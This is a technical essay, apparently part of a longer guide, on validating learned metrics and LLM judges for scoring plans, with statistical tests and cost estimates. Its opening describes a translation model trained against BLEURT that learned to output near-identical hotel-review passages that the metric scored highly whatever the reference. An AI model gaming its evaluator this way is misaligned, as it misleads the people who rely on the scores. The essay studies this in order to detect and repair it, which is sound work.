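The model trained against BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two nearly identical passages, which Yan and colleagues call universal translations, praising a hotel's location and staff and containing the non-existent German word "hilfehilfsbereit". BLEURT-20 scored such a passage at 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a wish for constant sunshine. The model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. The human translations had 11.55 bits, which means that practically all 3,003 were different.

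They traced the passages to the translation model's training set, which contained many similar hotel reviews, so such sentences were easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data also explains why it doesn't penalise these sentences. A planner's equivalent might be a list of stock advice, such as gathering what you need, following the instructions carefully and checking the result. Such a plan fits any goal but is too general to achieve one. We can only guess whether a plan metric would reward it.

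The collapse occurred when the models translated from English into German or Chinese. When they translated into English, training against BLEURT also raised COMET scores. This is somewhat reassuring for developers whose plans are written in English, but it shows only that these training runs did not expose a flaw in how BLEURT scores English.

Two remedies worked in the German experiment. The first mixed the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the reference word by word. The second trained the model against BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, and the repeated sentences disappeared with both pairings. But no people rated the translations, so a weakness common to all the metrics would have gone unnoticed.

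Developers can also repair the metric. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, added synthetic examples of common failures to their metric's training data, including fluent translations unrelated to the source. The problem does not seem solved for metrics in general, since Lavie and colleagues still list fluent but irrelevant text among the weaknesses found in 2025.

### Does measurement alone avoid the problem?

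None of this matters if the metric is used only to measure plans, and not to select them or train the planner, because its rare errors then stay rare. Universal translations are practically absent from ordinary outputs, and Yan and colleagues needed thousands of training steps to make them common. The good results for BLEURT-20 in 2024 are consistent with this.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the best score has optimised against the metric, if only mildly. The planner may also come from another company that optimised it against a similar metric. Yan and colleagues found that scores from metrics built on the same language model, such as BLEURT and BERTScore, moved together during training. Optimising against one could therefore exploit errors in the other.

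Selection of this kind affects real competitions, where some translation systems generate many candidates and use a metric to choose the output. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their metric-based ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* might favour such systems and that the human ranking would replace it.

Lavie and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be. In an analysis of systems that "hill-climb" metrics, they recalculated system-level agreement with raters for a selected group of translation systems. COMET-22's agreement was 0.709 for all systems and 0.770 for the selected ones, while BERTScore's hardly changed, from 0.770 to 0.764, so COMET-22 no longer trailed BERTScore. BLEU's agreement also hardly changed. Some systems had probably been optimised against COMET or a similar metric, which would explain part of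 the learned metrics' poor performance that year, but not their results on single passages.

### A procedure for testing a plan metric

The tests below go from cheap to expensive, and a metric that fails an early one needs repair before anyone pays for the next.

1. **Mismatched references.** Score each plan against the reference for a different goal. A plan for making tea should score low against a reference for changing a tyre. This needs no labels, and any plan that scores well against many unrelated references is a candidate for a universal plan.
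2. **Minimal edits.** Write pairs of harmful and harmless edits for about 50 goals and have raters confirm which plans still work. Report the results separately for order, omissions, objects, quantities and negation, since NegBLEURT shows that a metric can be excellent at one and useless at another.
3. **Held-out planners and goals.** Have raters label plans from a planner that contributed nothing to the training set, preferably a stronger one, and for new goals if users will bring new goals. Score the same plans with BERTScore and with a version of the metric that receives only the candidate plan. If the trained metric's lead over BERTScore shrinks on the new plans, drift is the likely cause. If the plan-only version does almost as well as the full metric, the full metric may be judging plans mostly by how they read.
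4. **Fresh labels after optimisation.** Whenever the metric has helped to select or train a planner, have raters label a new random sample of the plans that users would receive. Labels collected earlier cannot reveal a flaw that was too rare to appear in them.

Suppose the metric passes 60% of a planner's plans and raters pass 58%. After the developer trains the planner against the metric, the figures are 85% and 62%. With 200 labelled plans each time, each of the raters' figures has a margin of error of about 7 points, so their 4-point rise is not clear evidence that the planner improved. The gap between the metric and the raters, however, has grown from 2 points to 23. The developer should stop training, read the plans that the metric passed and the raters rejected, and add them to the metric's training set with their labels. The repaired metric then needs to be tested on another new sample,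 because the plans used to repair it are now part of its training data.

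## Comparison studies: fine-tuned metrics, prompted language models and small human samples

A developer can now ask a strong language model whether a plan would work instead of training a metric. Such a prompted judge needs no labels to start, and it takes the goal as input, which BLEURT does not. A fine-tuned metric is therefore worth building only if it agrees with raters better than a judge does, or agrees equally well and costs less to run. The earlier comparison of PGOS-FA with a judge does not settle this, because PGOS-FA had not been trained on ratings.

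### Travel plans: a small network against prompted judges

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on 72 travel plans, each with an outcome that a person had rated from 1 to 5. These ratings cover more than correctness. For example, one reply got a 1 because it offered luxury dining to someone who wanted a cheap trip to Hong Kong.

The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT, on 37 of the plans. The model had no reference plans for comparison, so it was a plan critic, not a similarity metric. The judge was Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B, prompted with some of the rated plans as examples. The team tried five random sets of examples, each covering the range of ratings, and kept the set that brought the judge's scores closest to the training ratings. The judge therefore used the ratings too, although its parameters didn't change.

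On validation plans, the fine-tuned network reached a Kendall's τ of 0.298 ± 0.472 and the judge 0.558 ± 0.131 (95% intervals over five runs). The network's interval runs from −0.17 to 0.77 and contains the judge's entire interval. Its width implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between training runs, so one run could rank the plans well and the next could rank them backwards.

The intervals leave out the uncertainty from having so few plans. Only 35 were left for validation and testing combined, and even if all 35 formed a single set, τ would have a margin of error of about 0.23.

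On the test plans, the judge's lead mostly disappeared. The judges in the next table used the raters' original instructions, without examples.

| Method | Kendall's τ, test plans |
|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.22 ± 0.20 |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 ± 0.13 |
| Judge, Qwen3-32B | 0.28 ± 0.19 |
| AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | 0.37 ± 0.08 |

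The network had hardly any training. Three passes through 37 plans in batches of 16 amount to nine parameter updates, compared with 40,000 for the original BLEURT. We can therefore conclude little from the experiment about a network trained on thousands of labelled plans. A shortage of labels may not be the only problem, though, since the same method reached a τ of only 0.04 on HelpSteer2, a collection of about 20,000 rated chatbot answers.

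In a few cases the fine-tuned network scored higher than the judge with examples. Its τ was 0.218 against 0.144 for ratings of the AI agent's behavior while planning the trip, and 0.210 against 0.145 for product descriptions. Both leads are much smaller than the network's margins of about 0.24. Averaged over all the rating tasks, most of them unrelated to plans, the network scored 0.108 and the judge 0.323.

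### Combining several judges

AutoMetrics, the system that Ryan and colleagues built, uses the labels to choose and weight judges instead of training a network on text. It works in four stages:

1. A language model looks at outputs with high and low ratings and writes 15 criteria for judging them. Five of these come with a definition of each score from 1 to 5. The system adds one judge with rated examples and one with an automatically improved prompt.
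2. It adds published metrics from a bank of 48, of which 19 work without references, and selects the 30 candidates that seem most relevant.
3. It scores the training outputs with all 30, weights them by regression, keeps the five with the largest weights and fits the regression again. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight.
4. It writes a report listing the chosen metrics and their weights.

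The regression method is partial least squares, which suits cases with few labels and many overlapping metrics. Let each column xₖ of X hold one metric's standardised scores, and let y hold the ratings. The method finds the weights w, with Σwₖ² = 1, that maximise

cov(Xw, y)² = (Σ wₖ cov(xₖ, y))².

The maximum occurs when each weight is proportional to that metric's covariance with the ratings, or to its correlation, since the scores are standardised. Two metrics with correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 would have weights of 0.8 and 0.6.

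With 37 labels, criteria can easily overfit the training plans. One rubric for travel plans rewards the use of local culture, and its description of a weak plan mentions leaving out KFC at Christmas, a Japanese custom that doesn't help in judging a trip to Hawaii. Feasibility and realism, the criterion closest to a correctness label, had the smallest of the five weights, though all five were similar.

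Adding the published metrics to the pool also reduced agreement on the travel plans, from a τ of 0.433 to 0.329 on validation data. Ryan and colleagues suspect that some of those metrics matched the few training ratings by chance. On three larger datasets, none of which contained plans, agreement levelled off at about 80 labels.

In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) combined a language-model judge with a small trained network. The judge, GPT-3.5, answered nine questions about each conversation between a user and an IT help system, giving a probability for every possible answer. The network learned to predict from these probabilities how each of 24 human annotators would answer.

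Training used 741 sets of human ratings. The root-mean-square error in predicting a user's satisfaction on a four-point scale fell below 0.5, about half that of the uncorrected judge. Correcting only the judge's answer to the overall-satisfaction question helped much less, so most of the gain came from the other eight questions. For plans, a developer could ask the judge separately about order, omissions and feasibility, then train such a network on correctness labels. The network would have far fewer parameters to learn than BLEURT, because the judge has already processed the text.

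### Robot plans: one judge and three raters

In *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly*, Park, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had models criticise and revise their own plans for a household robot, then used GPT-4o to decide whether the revised plans were better. To check GPT-4o's judgements, they had three people and three runs of GPT-4o compare 30 pairs of plans, choosing the better plan or a tie on each criterion. The table gives the raters' agreement, corrected for chance.

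| Criterion | Raters with each other | Judge with raters | Judge with itself | Judge's share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the request | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 69% |
| Order of steps | 0.475 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 65% |
| Completeness | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.850 | 86% |
| Fit with the scene | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.800 | 75% |
| Overall quality | 0.250 | 0.442 | 0.950 | 88% |

On overall quality, the judge agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with one another. This is possible because individual raters are noisy. If we use the agreement between raters, 0.25, as the reliability R, the √R ceiling described earlier is 0.5, and the judge's 0.442 is 88% of that. The last column repeats this calculation for each criterion. These estimates are rough because the coefficients are not correlations and there were only 30 pairs.

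By this measure, the judge did worst on coverage and order, the two criteria most closely related to whether a plan works. Its runs agreed closely with each other, so its answers are repeatable, but they could still be wrong.

Park and colleagues also had a simulated robot follow plans for arranging blocks into shapes such as a smiley face, and a person checked the result. Revision raised the success rate by 26 percentage points for a 12-billion-parameter model and by 17 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. When GPT-4o compared household plans, the larger model appeared to improve more. Its revised plans won by about 80 points, and the smaller model's won by 70. The tasks and scales differ, and the larger model's original block plans were already better, so this only hints that GPT-4o can misjudge which planner has improved more.

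### Good agreement and a wrong comparison

Image generation provides clearer evidence. Some image generators first write a passage about what they will draw. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested what that passage contributes by replacing it with other text, such as a short description of the right subject. A language model that can read images then scored each picture from 0 to 2. The passages are plans for a picture rather than sequences of steps, and the raters judged the pictures, not the passages.

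In the first check, four people labelled 168 images, and the judge agreed with their majority more closely than pairs of people agreed with each other (weighted κ of 0.729, compared with an average of 0.531). A test for bias towards any version of the text found none, but it could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points.

Two people then rated pictures for 40 other prompts under several versions of the text. The ± values are standard errors.

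| Comparison | Gain according to people | Gain according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's own passage against no passage | 0.56 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Short description against no passage | 0.59 ± 0.12 | 0.70 ± 0.15 |
| Short description against own passage | 0.03 ± 0.11 | 0.38 ± 0.11 |

The judge underestimated the gain by 0.23 for the generator's own passage and overestimated it by 0.11 for the short description. Either difference could be due to chance, but they go in opposite directions, so they add up when the two versions are compared directly. Xu and colleagues accepted the human result and claimed only that the two versions were equally good. They also found that a lead of 0.13 in a different comparison fell to zero when a second model judged the same images.

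A judge can agree with raters on most plans and still rank two planners in the opposite order. Suppose raters call 60 of planner P's 100 plans correct and 65 of planner Q's 100, and a judge agrees with them on 90% of each planner's plans. If all ten mistakes on P's plans are failures that the judge accepts, P scores 70. If all ten mistakes on Q's plans are correct plans that it rejects, Q scores 55. The judge then puts P ahead by 15 points, while the raters put Q ahead by 5. The judge might make these mistakes because P's plans are written in a more polished style.

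A developer can check for this by having people rate both planners' plans for the same goals, then comparing the size of the gap between the planners as well as the agreement on single plans. A fine-tuned metric needs the same check.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues offer a formal rule for deciding whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The alternative annotator test requires only the judge's labels, so a developer can apply it to a fine-tuned metric as well. For yes/no labels of plans, it works as follows:

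1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen plans, and the judge labels them too.
2. Set one person aside. For each plan, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. Let ρ_f be the fraction of plans on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and ρ_h the fraction on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
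4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every person, and adjust for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For step 4, let dᵢ be 1 if the person does better on plan i, −1 if the judge does, and 0 for a tie. With d̄ for the mean and s for the standard deviation of these values over n plans, the test statistic is

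t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n).

Suppose that on 100 plans the person is closer to the others' ratings on 12, the judge is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. Then ρ_f = 0.88, ρ_h = 0.92, d̄ = 0.04 and s = 0.45. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.3 and the p-value is about 0.09, so the judge does not win. With ε = 0.2, t is −3.6 and the judge wins easily, even though the person did better more often. A judge that passes may therefore be slightly worse than the person but worth using because it is cheaper.

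Ties are common with three raters and yes/no labels. When the judge is compared with one rater and the other two disagree about a plan, either answer matches exactly one of them, so the plan counts as a tie. Only plans on which those two agree, and the judge and the compared rater differ, affect d̄. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for multiple tests also makes the threshold stricter than the usual 0.05. Two p-values of 0.018 or less are enough for the judge to beat two of the three raters.

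Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six language models on ten datasets, none of which contained plans. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt often helped, and on ratings of summaries it raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered performance in 45% of cases. These models date from 2024, so the results may underestimate current judges.

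The test does not check comparisons between planners. The judge that Xu and colleagues used agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another, so it might well have passed the test, at least with a large ε.

### Cost, speed and repeatability

Running cost hardly matters for ordinary evaluation. GPT-5 would cost about $2,100 to judge a million plans at the price Chang and colleagues gave, about $15 for 7,000 plans. BLEURT-20 would take about 63 hours to score them on one GPU without optimisation, which would cost roughly $130 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A training set of 800 plans, each rated once at $6, costs $4,800. The fine-tuned metric would therefore have to score about 2.4 million plans before its lower running cost covered the cost of its labels.

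Few developers evaluate that many plans, but training a planner against a metric can require millions of scores. Speed also matters in training, which pauses until each batch is scored. Such a project still needs fresh human labels, even if the metric is cheap to run.

A trained network with fixed parameters gives the same text practically the same score every time. A prompted judge is slightly less consistent, as the repeated GPT-4o runs showed. A bigger problem is that the company hosting a judge can update or withdraw it. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics developed with one language model performed worse when run on another. Anyone who changes the model should therefore recheck the judge on labelled plans, even if the new model is stronger.

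Fine-tuning also has a repeatability problem, since two training runs on the same labels can produce different metrics. The large interval for the travel-plan network is an extreme example. Developers should train several times and report the spread, not just the best run.

### Estimating quality from many scores and a few labels

A developer who wants to know how good a planner is on average does not have to choose between raters and a metric. Suppose people label n randomly chosen plans, and the metric scores those plans and many more from the same planner. Write ȳ for the mean label, m̄ₙ for the metric's mean on the labelled plans and m̄ for its mean on all the others. The combined estimate is

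μ̂ = ȳ − β(m̄ₙ − m̄),

where β sets how strongly the metric adjusts the human result. If the labelled plans happen to be better than usual, the metric's mean on them should be higher too, and the formula lowers the estimate. Statisticians call m a control variate. Chaganty and colleagues (2018) used this method to combine automatic metrics with human ratings of generated text.

For example, raters label 200 plans and judge 62% of them correct. The metric averages 0.58 on those plans and 0.54 on 5,000 others. With β = 0.8, the estimated share of correct plans is 0.62 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.588, or about 59%.

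For any fixed β, the estimate is right on average even if the metric is poor, because the two metric means have the same expected value and their difference averages to zero over repeated samples. This method requires new labels for a random sample of the planner's own plans, whereas the base-rate correction can use error rates measured on other planners.

The saving depends on the correlation r between the metric and the labels. With unlimited metric scores, m̄ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

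Var(μ̂) = (σᵧ² − 2β Cov(m, y) + β²σₘ²) / n.

This is lowest when β = Cov(m, y)/σₘ². Substituting that value, and using Cov(m, y) = rσₘσᵧ, gives

Var(μ̂) = σᵧ²(1 − r²) / n.

Human labels alone have a variance of σᵧ²/n. The metric therefore makes each label worth 1/(1 − r²) labels.

| Correlation r | Value of each label, 1/(1 − r²) | Labels needed to match 400 without a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.06 | 379 |
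| 0.50 | 1.33 | 300 |
| 0.60 | 1.56 | 256 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 76 |

The first row uses roughly the correlation that Lu and colleagues found between BERTScore and rated coverage of everyday plans. At $6 a label, a metric with that correlation saves about $130 on a $2,400 evaluation, while one with r = 0.6 saves about $860.

Disagreement between raters limits how many human labels a metric can save. The metric's correlation with the ratings, r, cannot exceed √R, where R is the reliability of the ratings, so each label used with the metric can replace at most 1/(1 − R) labels used alone. If R is 0.5, even a perfect metric only halves the number of labels needed.

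The benefit is also smaller when the metric scores fewer additional plans. With n labelled plans, N additional scored plans and the best choice of β, r² in the variance formula becomes r²N/(n + N). For r = 0.6 and 200 labelled plans, each label is worth 1.43 labels used without the metric if the metric scores 1,000 more plans, but only 1.22 if it scores 200 more.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea. For an average, its basic form sets β = 1, so the estimate is the metric's mean score on the unlabelled plans plus the mean difference, label minus score, on the labelled ones. Fixing β at 1 can make the estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. If the standard deviation of the metric's scores is three quarters that of the labels and r is 0.23, the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.23 × 0.75 + 0.75² = 1.22 times that of the labels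 alone. Estimating β from the labelled plans avoids most of this risk, although that estimate is noisy when there are few labels.

The formula also works for comparing two planners. Then y is the difference between the raters' scores for the two plans written for one goal, and m is the difference between the metric's scores. The relevant correlation is between these differences, and it may be lower than the correlation on single plans.

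The image study shows how much this can change a conclusion. Over all its prompts, the judge rated the short description 0.24 points higher than the generator's own passage. On the 40 prompts that people also rated, the difference was 0.38 points in the judge's ratings and 0.03 in people's. If those 40 prompts were a random sample, the combined estimate is 0.03 − β(0.38 − 0.24), which is between −0.11 and 0.03 for any β from 0 to 1, far below the judge's 0.24.

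The same arithmetic helps a developer decide whether to fine-tune. Suppose the developer normally uses 400 labels to evaluate each new planner, and 800 training labels would produce a metric with r = 0.6. The metric saves 144 labels per evaluation, so the total saved exceeds the 800 training labels in the sixth evaluation. But if a prompted judge already reaches r = 0.5 without training, it saves 100 labels per evaluation. Fine-tuning then saves only another 44 each time, and the additional savings don't exceed 800 labels until the nineteenth evaluation. The developer can use labels from one earlier evaluation to estimate the judge's correlation before collecting a training set.
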